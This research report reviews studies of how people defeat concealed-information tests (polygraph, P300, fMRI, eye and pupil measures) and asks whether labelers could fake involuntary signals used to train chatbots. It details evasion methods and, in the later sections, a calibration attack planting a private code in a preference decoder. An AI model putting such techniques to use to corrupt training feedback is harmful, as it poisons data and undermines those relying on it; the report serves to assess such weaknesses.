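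Breathing and heart rate are weaker signals of hidden knowledge than skin conductance. In a 2014 analysis of many laboratory studies, which Elaad and Zvi cite, hidden knowledge had an average effect of 1.55 standard deviations on skin conductance, 1.11 on breathing and 0.89 on heart rate. An organiser who dropped skin conductance to make cheating harder would therefore get less accurate readings from everyone else.

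### Are some people more inclined to cheat?

In most experiments, researchers told participants exactly which items to distort, but Elaad and Zvi let them choose how often to do so. They had 241 students read about an invented murder; 161 played the murderer and 80 were innocent. They told 120 of the murderers that they might confuse the polygraph by answering "yes" to some irrelevant items, which would falsely link those items to the crime. Passing the test earned extra course credit.

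Murderers with higher scores on a narcissism questionnaire used the trick more often. The correlation was 0.32, so narcissism accounted for about 10% of the variation. People who considered themselves good liars also used it somewhat more. Neither trait was related to how strongly people's bodies responded to the probes, so these people were no better at beating the test.

The trick worked poorly. On the same accuracy scale from 0.5 to 1, it lowered detection from 0.81 to 0.78 for skin conductance and from 0.81 to 0.74 for finger pulse, while detection from breathing rose from 0.68 to 0.72. None of these changes was statistically significant, although a comparison of average responses found a small decline for skin and pulse. The comparison group had only 41 murderers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Saying "yes" takes little effort, and the examiner can hear it.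 Elaad and Zvi expect hidden countermeasures, which demand more concentration, to work better.

### Can examiners spot countermeasures?

Examiners often say they can spot countermeasures, but the evidence is mostly against them. In the 2001 experiment, three instructors from the US Department of Defense's polygraph school studied the charts and rated how likely each person was to have used a countermeasure. Their ratings had an average correlation of −0.01 with what participants later admitted, and the instructors barely agreed with each other. They made 44 firm judgments that someone had used a countermeasure, and almost half of these were about innocent people. Honts and colleagues want examiners to stop treating such suspicions as a sign of guilt.

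Most of those participants had used mental methods or altered their breathing, and had no coaching. Physical methods leave more signs to detect. The National Research Council mentions some evidence that movement sensors can detect particular kinds of muscle tensing, though it regards their general value as unproven. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026), a professional examiner used a movement sensor in the seat while testing people about a mock theft.

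These sensors can't detect someone who sits still and thinks about something upsetting. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad consider mental countermeasures the most damaging kind, because even the most experienced examiners can't see them. Physical countermeasures tend to distort the readings more but are easier to catch. Japanese examiners watch for sighs, sniffing and frequent movement, and tell the person to stop. According to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, they also record several measures at once, because a thought that distorts skin conductance may not distort breathing.

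### What reviewers have concluded

In 2003 the National Research Council concluded that people can consciously alter every signal a polygraph measures, and that there was enough evidence to worry that they could learn to do so successfully. It did not say that trained spies can beat the test. Nobody had published research on people with extensive training and a strong motive, and the federal agencies the council asked for classified studies produced none. Most of the evidence that countermeasures have large effects came from Honts and his coworkers, and few researchers had checked whether a countermeasure changed the body's responses in the intended way.

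Later work fills some of these gaps. Ben-Shakhar (2011) reviews the experiments in *Countermeasures* and writes that it is "quite easy" to train people to raise their responses to neutral items. Ben-Shakhar also reports early signs that one brain-wave test resists countermeasures. Researchers outside Honts's group ran the 2016 and 2023 experiments and measured each signal separately instead of reporting only whether people passed. These experiments strengthen the case for treating skin conductance as the weak point and for combining it with breathing and heart rate.

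The later experiments are still unrealistic. Participants commit pretend crimes on a researcher's instructions and stand to lose a few dollars or some course credit. Elaad and Zvi's pretend murderers rated their guilt at 52 out of 100 and their excitement at about 54. The experiments might understate how well countermeasures work, since a spy could train for months. They might also overstate it, because a frightened suspect may be unable to concentrate on mental arithmetic, and because in most experiments researchers told participants which items to distort.

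Tests in real investigations don't show how well people beat the CIT. In the only two field studies of it that Ben-Shakhar found, Israeli police examiners missed 42% and 20% of guilty suspects and wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent ones. Countermeasures might account for some of the misses, but there are other possible explanations. The examiners asked each suspect only two or so questions, and they did so just after a comparison question test, which may have dulled the suspects' responses. Some suspects may also have forgotten the details of the crime.

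## Are brain and eye signals harder to fake?

A person can make their palms sweat by pressing their toes to the floor. In 2004 Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues showed in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* that a few small finger and toe movements were often enough to defeat a version of the CIT based on brain signals, even though the brain response starts within half a second. David Lykken, who invented the CIT, had thought this unlikely in 1998. Since the 2004 study, researchers have made brain tests harder to beat, mostly by redesigning the task. Gaze is harder to control when the task makes people look at everything than when they can look wherever they like.

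### A brain response to rare, meaningful items

The P300 is a brief rise in the voltage that EEG electrodes measure at the scalp. It follows an item that is rare and meaningful to the person, such as their own name in a list of strangers' names. The "P" stands for positive and the "300" for a delay of 300 milliseconds, although the response can come as late as 800 milliseconds after the item appears.

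A typical test works like this:

1. A screen shows six dates, one at a time, about three seconds apart. One is the person's birthday (the probe) and four are irrelevants. The sixth is a target, a date that the examiner has told the person to look out for.
2. The person presses "yes" for the target and "no" for everything else, which means denying their own birthday. Missing the target would show that they weren't paying attention.
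3. Each date appears at least 30 times, because a single response is hard to pick out from the brain's other activity.
4. Software draws 100 random samples from the person's own recordings and compares the average response to the probe with the average response to the irrelevants. If the probe's is larger in at least 90 samples, the person counts as recognising it. For someone who doesn't recognise it, the expected number is 50.

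*P300 in detecting concealed information and deception* (Rosenfeld, 2019) puts the accuracy of such tests at 85% to 100% in the laboratory, slightly better than the polygraph version. In the 2014 analysis of laboratory studies, hidden knowledge had an average effect of 1.89 standard deviations on the P300, more than on skin conductance.

### Giving the other items a meaning

The target is an ordinary date that produces a P300 because the examiner attached a task to it. The person being tested can beat the test by secretly attaching tasks to the irrelevants, so that these dates also produce P300s and the probe no longer stands out.

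Rosenfeld and his coworkers first tried this on 33 students, 22 of whom acted out a theft with six details to remember, such as the stolen item and the color of the paper lining the drawer. Half of the thieves learned five covert acts, one for each category of irrelevant item. They pressed one of two fingers slightly harder against their leg, wiggled one of their big toes, or imagined the experimenter slapping them in the face. The test identified 9 of the 11 thieves who did nothing (82%) but only 2 of the 11 who used the covert acts (18%). It also wrongly flagged 1 of the 11 innocent students.

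In earlier work, counting backward by sevens had little effect on the P300, although it weakens the polygraph version of the CIT. Counting is a general distraction that doesn't give any particular item a meaning. People who want to fake a signal therefore have to know something about what produces it.

In the second experiment, psychology students tried to hide their birthdays in three weekly sessions.

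| Week | Instructions | Identified from the P300 | Reaction times to irrelevants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No countermeasure | 12 of 13 (92%) | Normal |
| 2 | Covert acts for three of the four irrelevants | 6 of 12 (50%) | More than doubled for most people |
| 3 | Stop using the covert acts | 7 of 12 (58%) | Back to normal |

In the second week, reaction times revealed the students' covert acts, because they had to remember which act went with which date before pressing the button. Even the fastest of them responded to the irrelevant dates more slowly than anyone had in the first week. Reaction times worked less well for catching the thieves. Five of the 11 who used covert acts were as quick as those who used none, and all five beat the test. In a follow-up, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that people could easily slow down on every item, which hid the difference between items.

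The third week's result is more worrying for an examiner, because five of the 12 students still escaped detection even though their reaction times confirmed that they had stopped using the covert acts. Repetition doesn't explain this, because the test identified nine of ten people in a comparison group in both the first and third weeks. The experimental group's response to their own birthdays had shrunk in the second week and stayed small in the third. The researchers had seen the same pattern in a pilot study but couldn't say what caused it.

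### Brain scans and redirected memories

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow throughout the brain while a person is in a scanner. Companies were already selling it as a lie detector when *Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) reported the first test of countermeasures against it. The researchers used activity in two areas at the front of the brain to detect concealment, with 100% accuracy when people did nothing to resist. Accuracy fell to 33% when people covertly moved their fingers and toes, much like the movements that beat the P300 test.

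Such movements leave a trace because planning them activates the part of the brain that controls movement. *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019) tested a method that involves no movement. Twenty people hid a secret digit among five others. They concentrated on the secret digit's font, size and color to make it less meaningful, and thought of personal memories connected with each irrelevant digit to make those digits more meaningful. They had only 12 practice trials.

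Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers analysed selected brain regions known to respond in such tests. It didn't fall significantly when they analysed the whole brain, but that method was relatively inaccurate even without countermeasures, so it offers little protection. All participants did the countermeasure condition last, after eight runs in the scanner, so tiredness or boredom may account for some of the drop.

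Hsu and colleagues adapted their method from a 2015 experiment by Melina Uncapher and coworkers, who used fMRI to tell whether a person had seen a face before. Participants learned to make the decoder classify a new face as familiar by thinking of someone who resembled it and reliving memories of that person. To make it classify a familiar face as new, they studied the lighting and other technical qualities of the photograph. The decoder's accuracy was well above chance with cooperative people but fell to chance when participants used these strategies.

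Trying not to remember seems to work less well. Studies in 2013 and 2015 reported that people could shrink their P300 by suppressing a memory. Rosenfeld, who co-wrote the second study, has since questioned both. The first used the older, vulnerable test, and some of its groups had rehearsed the crime details more than others. The second used an unusually high share of targets, which had probably weakened the P300 already, and the effect appeared with only one of two ways of measuring it. In later experiments from the same laboratory, telling people to suppress a memory either made no difference or made the P300 larger.

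### Separating recognition from the task

Rosenfeld's laboratory responded to its own countermeasure with a new test, the Complex Trial Protocol, in 2008. In the older test, people look out for the target while also recognising the probe. Dividing attention between two tasks makes the P300 smaller, which leaves less of a difference for the examiner to detect. The new test puts the two tasks one after the other:

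1. A date appears, either the probe or an irrelevant. The person presses a button that means only "I saw it", whichever date it is.
2. Between one and two seconds later, a row of identical digits appears. The person presses one button for a row of ones and another for any other row.

Occasional surprise questions about the last date force people to keep reading the dates. In a three-week experiment like the earlier one, the test identified 11 of 12 people in the first week, 10 of 11 in the second, when they used countermeasures, and 11 of 12 in the third. With only 11 people, the second week's result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. But in a later mock theft, the test identified all 12 thieves who used countermeasures and 10 of the 12 who didn't, and wrongly flagged one of 12 innocent people.

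The good result in 2008 may have had another cause. Participants had countered all four irrelevants, so the probe was the only date without a secret task, and a reviewer pointed out that this might make it stand out even more. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2010), in *Countermeasure Mechanisms in a P300-Based Concealed Information Test*, confirmed this by comparing people who responded to every item except the probe with people who responded to every item. The P300 to the probe was larger in the first group. When innocent people left out a response to one irrelevant, their P300 to it was smaller than the first group's P300 to the probe. Being the only item without a response therefore seems to add to the effect of recognition, but not to replace it.

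A smarter strategy might be to counter only some of the irrelevant items, or the probe as well. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld (2011), in *The P300-Based, Complex Trial Protocol for Concealed Information Detection*, tested every number of countered items from one to five. Participants hid their birthday among four other dates and countered a date by silently thinking of a name, such as their own or their mother's.

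| Dates countered | Identified from the P300 | Flagged by slow reactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 13 | 1 of 12 |
| 1 irrelevant | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 2 irrelevants | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 irrelevants | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| All 4 irrelevants | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| All 4 irrelevants and the probe | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| None (innocent people) | 1 of 13 | 1 of 11 |

No strategy worked for more than one person in 12. Countering two or three of the irrelevant dates did narrow the gap between responses to the probe and to the other dates, so a less sensitive recording might have missed some of these people.

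### Slow reactions as a warning sign

The last column of the table is based on how quickly people pressed the "I saw it" button. Innocent people took 479 milliseconds on average to press it after an irrelevant date. The researchers flagged anyone whose average was above 662 milliseconds, which caught 41 of the 60 people who used countermeasures. This check doesn't depend on the P300, and someone who slows down on every date to hide the difference will still look slow overall.

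Reaction times reveal countermeasures only if people do the mental act before they press the button. In *A novel countermeasure against the reaction time index of countermeasure use*, Sokolovsky, Rothenberg and colleagues (2011) told 13 people to think of the name and press the button at the same moment. Their reaction times then looked the same as those of people using no countermeasure, but the P300 still identified 11 of the 13. According to Labkovsky and Rosenfeld, reaction times became informative again in a further experiment that raised the number of irrelevant dates from four to eight, presumably because it is harder to do both at once with more dates to keep track of.

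### Where the new test failed

The Complex Trial Protocol did much worse in two experiments that gave participants more to do, reported in *Assigned Versus Random Countermeasure-Like Responses in the P300-Based Complex Trial Protocol* (Meixner, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2009). Participants pressed a random button after each item in one experiment and a specific assigned button in the other.

| Button task | Identified without countermeasures | Identified with countermeasures |
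|---|---|---|
| Random | 11 of 12 | 4 of 11 |
| Assigned | 8 of 15 | 7 of 16 |

Meixner and colleagues blame the extra mental effort. This is plausible for the assigned buttons, since that version missed almost half of the people who weren't resisting. It is less convincing for the random buttons, because Labkovsky and Rosenfeld's participants also pressed buttons at random, and the test still identified 57 of the 60 who used countermeasures.

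The laboratory identified about 93% of the 108 people who used countermeasures in its 2008 experiment, the mock theft, and the two 2011 papers. Including the two 2009 experiments, which produced the laboratory's worst results, lowers that to about 82% of 135. Both rates are far higher than the 18% and 50% in the older tests.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the group that invented the test. Rosenfeld describes the first independent replication, published in 2016 by Gáspár Lukács and coworkers. In that study, the test identified more than 90% of people, even when they used the usual countermeasures, as long as the examiner knew which item was the probe.

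Sometimes the examiner doesn't know which item is the probe, for example when police want to find out which city a suspect plans to attack. The examiner then has to assume it is the item with the largest P300, and check whether that P300 is clearly larger than the second largest. In a mock terrorism experiment without countermeasures, this version identified 10 of 12 plotters and flagged none of 12 innocent people.

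Lukács and coworkers found a way to beat the test. Participants silently said one word, such as "dog", when they saw the probe or any of four irrelevant items, and another, such as "cat", when they saw either of the other two irrelevant items. The two "cat" items became the rare and meaningful ones and produced the largest responses. An examiner would have picked the wrong item, which is worse than getting no result. The test is therefore much better at confirming a suspicion than at discovering something the examiner doesn't know.

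### Measuring the reaction to a verdict

Another approach is to measure brain activity at a different moment, when people see feedback on their answers. In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) had 60 people steal a ring, while 30 innocent people walked around the same room. Participants then saw the names of the ring, a target and four other items, and denied recognising the ring. After each answer, the screen appeared to analyse their brain activity and showed "+4" for telling the truth or "−2" for lying. The verdicts on the ring and the four other items were random, but participants didn't know that.

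People who are hiding something care more about the verdict on the item they are hiding, so the feedback produces its own P300 brain response. Half of the thieves tried to beat the test by thinking of their first or last name when they saw two of the irrelevant items. The table shows how well each response separated thieves from innocent people, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Response measured | Thieves without countermeasures | Thieves with countermeasures |
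|---|---|---|
| P300 to the item | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| P300 to the feedback | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| All brain measures combined | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The countermeasure didn't defeat the feedback response, but it wasn't aimed at that response, and Zheng and colleagues tried only one strategy. Someone who understood the test could instead attach a secret meaning to the verdicts on irrelevant items. The method also relies on people believing that the machine can read their minds, and they may stop believing this once they learn that the verdicts are random.

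The bottom row shows that averaging several measures improved the test when nobody interfered. But when people used countermeasures, the combined score was worse than the feedback response alone, because the average included the response they had distorted.

### Where people look

*Looking to Deceive* (Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use their control over where they look to hide what they know. One group of 25 students stole an envelope from a professor's office and then tried to avoid detection, with no advice on how. A second group read the details of the theft but had nothing to hide, and a third didn't know the details. Everyone read unfinished sentences such as "From the professor's office, I stole" and then looked freely at four pictures for five seconds.

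The students who knew the details but had nothing to hide spent about 35% of the time looking at the crime picture. The thieves and the students who didn't know the details each averaged between 22% and 24%. The best classifier separated the openly knowledgeable students from the ignorant ones with 92% accuracy. It separated thieves from ignorant students with only 66% accuracy, correctly identifying 14 of the 25 thieves.

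The thieves needed no training, but the test may have made evasion unusually easy because the instructions said that only one picture completed the sentence correctly. Students with nothing to hide may have looked at the correct picture deliberately, as if answering a quiz. If so, a thief only had to avoid giving the answer, which is easier than suppressing an automatic reaction.

Gaze is harder to control when people need to look at the pictures for another reason. In *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces*, Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues (2023) showed people four faces for five seconds and then asked whether a single face had been among them. When one of the four was a celebrity, people tended to look at that face during the first second and then avoid it, probably because they needed the time to memorise the strangers. Neither telling them to hide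 their recognition nor advising them to look equally at every face changed this pattern.

Two more groups of 15 watched a three-minute slideshow that explained the pattern. Halfway through the test, one group saw the explanation again and the other saw a graph of their own gaze. Only the people who saw the graph managed to remove the pattern, and they did not get worse at the memory task.

They still didn't beat the classifiers, which combined the time spent on each face with the number of looks and visits. In the second half of the test, a classifier fitted to each person's own data told famous faces from unknown ones with a score of 0.99. A classifier fitted to other people scored a perfect 1, but that result is hard to trust. When the researchers labeled the faces at random, a classifier of this kind still scored 0.82, where guessing should give about 0.5. All the participants also knew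 the celebrities, so Delmas and colleagues used trials without a famous face as a substitute for innocent people. The feedback showed people only the visible pattern, not how the classifier was scoring them, which they would have needed to know to beat it.

### Pupils and faster pictures

Keeping the eyes still may take effort, and effort widens the pupil. Chen, Mathôt and Akyürek (2026), in *Subtle Gaze and Pupil Dynamics*, looked for this effect by showing people a stream of moving faces, with a new face every 0.3 seconds, that sometimes included their own mother or father. Where people looked revealed little, but their pupils widened more and faster for the parent than for strangers.

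The effect was clear on average but unreliable for individuals. The speed of pupil widening identified 55% of people who had to keep their eyes on a central dot and 33% of those who could look around freely. An earlier version with still pictures had identified 23%. These rates are low for a parent's face, which should be one of the most familiar sights. Milosavljević and colleagues left pupil size out of their analysis because they couldn't keep the lighting constant.

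The faces appear quickly to leave participants no time for countermeasures. Chen and colleagues cite EEG experiments that showed ten items per second and still detected people's names when they tried to react strongly to other items. Their own study didn't test countermeasures against the pupil measure, so its low detection rates come from people who weren't trying to cheat.

### How much practice people had

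Among these tests, the Complex Trial Protocol has the best record against deliberate countermeasures, provided the examiner knows which item to look for. The P300 to feedback and the gaze test with a memory task also resisted faking, but each was tested only on small groups and against few strategies. Free gaze failed against people with no training, and the older P300 test and fMRI failed against people who had learned a countermeasure shortly beforehand.

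The tests that resisted faking were tried on equally inexperienced people. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld's participants had to recite which name went with which date three times without a mistake before they began. No one in these experiments practised for weeks or watched their own P300 while learning to change it. In the face test, seeing a single graph of their own gaze was enough to help people do what instructions alone had not enabled.

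Practice would probably help most by making people faster. In the 2004 mock theft, the three countermeasure users who responded fastest to the irrelevant items all beat the test, while the two slowest did not. Rosenfeld and colleagues expected that highly motivated people could become quick enough to hide their countermeasures. Rosenfeld also considers the "dog" and "cat" method difficult without a lot of practice. The need for practice would protect an examiner who tests a suspect once, without warning, but not one who tests the same person every week.

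## Would involuntary signals resist a labeler who wants to steer?

Involuntary signals would probably not resist a labeler who wants to steer for long, although the evidence is indirect. A labeler has far more time to practise than a suspect and may also help calibrate the decoder. People can learn within a few hours to raise their skin conductance or change the size of their pupils. Involuntary signals offer no protection against labelers whose sincere reactions favor their own interests. Very fast brain responses and decoders calibrated on other people would be harder to manipulate, but neither has yet proved useful for judging chatbot answers.

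### A suspect and a labeler

Lie-detection experiments apply only partly to labeling. The table compares a typical test with a labeling job in which a decoder replaces the click.

| | Lie-detection test | Labeling job | Effect on a steerer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test infers | Whether a person recognises an item | Which answer a person prefers | Helps, because the organiser doesn't know what an honest reading would be | Inference, with some support from the CIT |
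| Who sets the contrast | The examiner picks a probe and several irrelevants | The organiser picks two answers | Helps, because there is only one other item to react to | Inference |
| Number of trials | Often dozens per item, for one verdict | Usually one per answer, over hundreds of pairs | Helps, but constant faking is tiring | Inference |
| Practice | Usually minutes | Weeks or months | Helps | Evidence from biofeedback |
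| Feedback | Usually none | Depends on the system | Helps if labelers can see how the decoder read them | Evidence from biofeedback and gaze tests |
| Stakes | Small in experiments, severe in real cases | Pay, plus any outside stake | Unclear | Inference |

The most important difference may be what the organiser knows beforehand. The Complex Trial Protocol worked well when the examiner knew which item was the probe, but when the examiner didn't, people beat the test by silently saying two words to themselves. An organiser who wants to discover a labeler's preference never knows beforehand which item is the probe.

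A labeler also doesn't need to succeed every time. Suppose the flat owner really prefers the balanced answer in every pair about holiday lets, and the decoder reads honest reactions correctly 80% of the time. If the owner can fake the opposite reaction in half of the pairs, the decoder will report each side equally often. A suspect with that success rate would have an even chance of being caught, but the owner has removed their true preference from the labels. The owner can also choose to fake reactions only in the few pairs that matter to them.

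Some systems might accidentally train labelers to fake their signals. Zhang and colleagues' image generator tries again whenever its decoder detects dissatisfaction, so users can tell what the decoder has just detected. A labeler could try different thoughts and keep the ones that produce the desired result.

The effect of the stakes is harder to predict. Most people probably care less about the difference between two chatbot answers than about their own birthday or a ring they have stolen. A weaker natural reaction would be easier to mask with a deliberate one, but also harder for the organiser to read.

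### Misleading the decoder during calibration

Harada and Oseki propose calibrating a decoder on a small set of labeled recordings, then using it to label a larger, unlabeled set. This saves work but makes the calibration labels unusually influential. If 100 judgments calibrate a decoder that produces 10,000 labels, one false judgment among the 100 can do much more harm than an ordinary false label.

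The simplest attack is to lie during calibration, and its effect depends on what the decoder receives. If the decoder receives the text as well as the signal, it could learn from the flat owner's false labels to rate arguments against restrictions as good, and it might then do so no matter who is reading.

A decoder that receives only the signal can't tell what a question is about. If the owner lies about holiday lets in 5% of the calibration questions, the decoder should still learn the honest pattern from the other 95%. The owner would have to lie about nearly everything to reverse the decoder's readings, and a few spot checks would reveal that.

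A cleverer labeler could label every answer honestly during calibration, but press their toes to the floor whenever they read one they like. The decoder is trained to detect whatever separates liked answers from disliked ones, so it may learn to detect the toe press. Afterwards, the labeler can press their toes while reading any answer they want the model to give. Checking the calibration labels wouldn't reveal the trick, because they were all true.

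Nobody appears to have tried this on a preference decoder, but many brain-computer interfaces work in a similar way. In some, a person imagines moving their left or right hand, and software learns to tell the two brain patterns apart. The person can then use these patterns to move a cursor, and improves by watching where it goes. An organiser who wants involuntary feedback needs to prevent the control over brain signals that designers of these devices want users to gain.

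### Learning to change a reaction

If the calibration was honest, a labeler who wants to steer has to change the reaction itself. Trying to feel less emotion doesn't change the skin's response much. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of dozens of experiments in which people tried to reduce a negative feeling, either by thinking about the situation differently (reappraisal) or by trying to suppress the feeling or its expression.

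| Signal | Strategy | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance level | Reappraisal | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Skin conductance level | Suppression | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Heart rate | Reappraisal | −0.09 |
| Depth of breathing | Suppression | −0.29 |
| Activity of the frowning muscle | Reappraisal | −0.32 |
| Blink when startled | Person's own choice | −0.62 |

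The averages for skin conductance combine very different results. Reappraisal lowered skin conductance by 0.87 standard deviations in one experiment and raised it by 1.13 in another. The result for startled blinks comes from only five groups of people.

Facial expressions are much easier to control than skin conductance. *Which emotion regulation strategy is efficient for whom?* reports an experiment in which reappraisal and suppression reduced facial expressions by about half for pleasant pictures and by 70% or more for unpleasant ones. Neither strategy changed skin conductance.

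Zaehringer and colleagues explain that facial muscles and startled blinks show more about whether a feeling is pleasant than skin conductance and pupil size do. These more informative signals are also among the easiest to change, which is a problem for an organiser who wants to know which answer a labeler likes. Heart rate is an exception, since it also depends on whether a feeling is pleasant but hardly changed when people tried to control their emotions.

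Raising skin conductance is easier than lowering it. For *The effects of a Self-Alert Training (SAT) program in adults with ADHD* (Salomone, Fleming and colleagues, 2015), trainers taught adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder to do it in steps:

1. Participants heard a loud noise five times and watched their skin conductance rise on a screen.
2. They tried to recreate the feeling of alertness when the trainer said "now".
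3. They did the same at moments they chose themselves, first with the screen and then without it.

All participants learned the technique in two sessions of about 80 minutes, which also included lessons and attention exercises. They could take as long as they needed to produce five clear rises, so the result doesn't show how often an attempt failed. They then took a sensor and a laptop home and practised for an average of 3.5 hours over five weeks. A labeler could practise the same way with their own equipment.

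There is less evidence that people can learn to lower skin conductance. *Feasibility of a Single-Session Electrodermal Biofeedback Intervention for State Anxiety* reports a decrease after one session of feedback, but a follow-up study didn't consistently reproduce it.

People can also learn to control their pupils. In *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback* (Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues, 2023), 27 people practised widening their pupils by imagining emotional scenes and narrowing them by imagining safe, relaxing ones. A circle on the screen changed size with their pupils. Another 27 people used the same strategies but saw a circle that changed size with someone else's pupils.

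Each person practised for 15 minutes a day on three days, not counting rests. Those who saw their own pupil size gained much better control, and they could still control their pupils after the researchers removed the feedback. The type of feedback accounted for about half of the differences in control between people (plausibly anywhere from 17% to 67%). A separate group of 25 people had some control before any training, just from reading about the strategies.

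*Pupil-based arousal self-regulation* (Imhof, Raschle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this control would hide a reaction to something unpleasant. After similar training, 23 people listened to negative and neutral sounds while trying to widen their pupils, narrow them or do neither. Their pupils widened more for the negative sounds in all three conditions. Trying to change pupil size in either direction increased the response to both kinds of sound, possibly because of the effort.

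The pupils therefore still gave some information about the sounds, but participants had to use the same strategy for several sounds in a row, regardless of what they heard. A labeler who wants to steer could instead make the effort only while reading the answer they want to win. If the decoder interpreted wider pupils as interest, even an attempt to narrow them might help that answer. The labeler wouldn't need to change their feelings either, since participants rated the sounds as equally intense whether or not they were controlling their pupils.

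Brain responses can also change with instructions alone. In *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 40 people a CIT about stolen earrings. Half had acted as the thief and tried to suppress their reactions. The others had watched a video of the theft and reacted naturally. About 0.6 seconds after the words appeared, the response to the earrings was larger than the response to other items by 7.4 microvolts in the witnesses but only 1.7 in the thieves.

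The thieves still reacted more to the earrings than to the other items, so suppression didn't remove the signal. Suppression may not explain the whole difference between thieves and witnesses, because being a thief differs from being a witness in other ways. Feng and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who tried to conceal their knowledge had responses similar to or larger than those of people who didn't.

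Controlling a chosen brain rhythm may take longer to learn than controlling the skin or pupils. Salomone and colleagues write that people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder need 30 to 40 sessions of neurofeedback, which shows them their own brain activity, before their disorder improves significantly. A person might learn to control the signal sooner than that. Even 40 sessions would be feasible for someone who labels every working day and has a large outside stake.

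### Sincere reactions that favor one side

The flat owner may not need to fake anything. They might see that answer A is fairer and still be alarmed by it, because restrictions would cost them money. If the organiser asks which answer is fairer, an honest owner clicks on A, but a decoder that correctly detects the alarm outputs B. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 labelers chose A, ten such owners among the 60 would produce a tie.

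None of these owners would be steering, but the training data would contain the same bias as if they had lied. A more accurate decoder would make that bias worse.

Research on errors gives this possibility some support. *Errare machinale est*, a review of error-related potentials in brain-machine interfaces, reports that the brain's response to a mistake seems to depend on how much mistakes matter in the task. *Motivational Influences on Performance Monitoring and Cognitive Control Across the Adult Lifespan* describes an experiment in which young adults could earn 5 or 100 points per trial, and the researchers later converted the points into money. The participants performed equally well either way, but their brains responded much more strongly to mistakes when 100 points were at stake.

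Other experiments found no such effect. The same review describes one in which money improved performance but left the brain response unchanged, perhaps because all the participants were already highly motivated. In *Long-Distance Runners and Sprinters Show Different Performance Monitoring*, the response was about 10 microvolts with or without extra motivation.

Personal differences may explain some of the disagreement. *Social context effects on error-related brain activity* concludes that the response depends on how relevant people find the incentives. For example, people who valued contact with others reacted more strongly to mistakes during social evaluation. By analogy, an answer about holiday lets might provoke a stronger response in a flat owner than in someone with no interest in the subject. However, these experiments measured reactions to people's own mistakes, not to text they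 disagreed with.

If the reward depends on the size of the reaction, the people with the most at stake will have the most influence. A campaign group could send its most committed members and let them react naturally, without training anyone to fake. Those reactions are legitimate evidence if the panel is meant to show how strongly residents feel, and the organiser then needs to recruit a representative panel. But if the panel is meant to judge fairness, the strength of a reaction is the wrong thing for the decoder to measure.

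### The best case for the signals

The strongest argument for brain signals is their speed. According to *Errare machinale est*, the first response to a mistake appears within 50 to 100 milliseconds, which leaves no time to decide to fake it. Meissner and colleagues' trained participants took about a second to produce a clear difference between widening and narrowing their pupils. Feng and colleagues found only weak evidence that suppression changed the brain's response at 0.4 seconds, but it seemed to have a large effect at 0.6 seconds.

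This advantage would be difficult to use in labeling. The fastest response follows a person's own mistake, such as pressing the wrong key, and a labeler reading an answer hasn't made one. They can react to the content only once they have read enough to understand it. Decoders also often use longer recordings. Kim used two seconds of EEG per reading, which is long enough to include deliberate reactions.

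People can also prepare. Imhof and colleagues' participants began controlling their pupils two seconds before each sound. The people who beat the older P300 test had given the irrelevant items secret meanings before the test began. A flat owner who sees a question about holiday lets has a similar chance to prepare before either answer appears.

An organiser could give labelers less warning by mixing subjects at random and showing answers a few words at a time. Labelers would then have to react as they read. They could still follow a fixed rule, such as thinking of their own name whenever they see the word "restrictions". Surprise also causes its own brain response, so the organiser would have to make sure one side's arguments weren't more unexpected than the other's.

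Measuring several signals at once makes faking harder only if people can't change them together. In Meissner and colleagues' experiments, heart rate was higher when people widened their pupils than when they narrowed them, and the difference grew with training. After training, people with better control of their pupils also tended to change their heart rate more. *Modulating cortical excitability and cortical arousal by pupil self-regulation* reports that people with this training could also affect a marker of arousal in the brain. One mental strategy might therefore produce consistent signs of excitement on several sensors.

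Consistently faking calm looks harder. When Imhof and colleagues' participants tried to narrow their pupils during a sound, their hearts slowed, but their pupils responded more strongly to the sound than when they didn't try. Suppression may also leave a trace in the brain. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the thieves showed a slow wave at the front of the head nearly two seconds after seeing the stolen item, but the witnesses didn't. The wave tended to be larger in people who reported more effort, though effort accounted for only about 14% of the variation in its size.

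Calibrating the decoder on other people would prevent a labeler from teaching it false meanings or a private code. Kim did this and kept the decoder fixed during training, but suggests updating it occasionally as a person's brain responses change. Each update based on a labeler's own data would give them a chance to distort it.

This protection doesn't stop labelers from changing their reactions after calibration, and it can make the readings much less accurate. Santaniello and colleagues' decoder did no better than chance on new people. Kim used a robot's known mistakes for calibration, but reactions to those mistakes are a poor guide to how people choose between two reasonable answers.

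### When the decoder mostly reads the text

An organiser can also limit faking by letting the decoder rely mainly on the text. Suppose it calculates

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,t + w\,s$$

where $t$ is the preference it would predict from the text alone, $s$ is the labeler's measured reaction, and $w$ is the weight on that reaction. A positive score favors answer A. If $t$ is 0.5 and reactions range from −1 to 1, the possible scores are as follows.

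| Weight on the reaction | Lowest score | Highest score | Can the labeler change the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | No |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |

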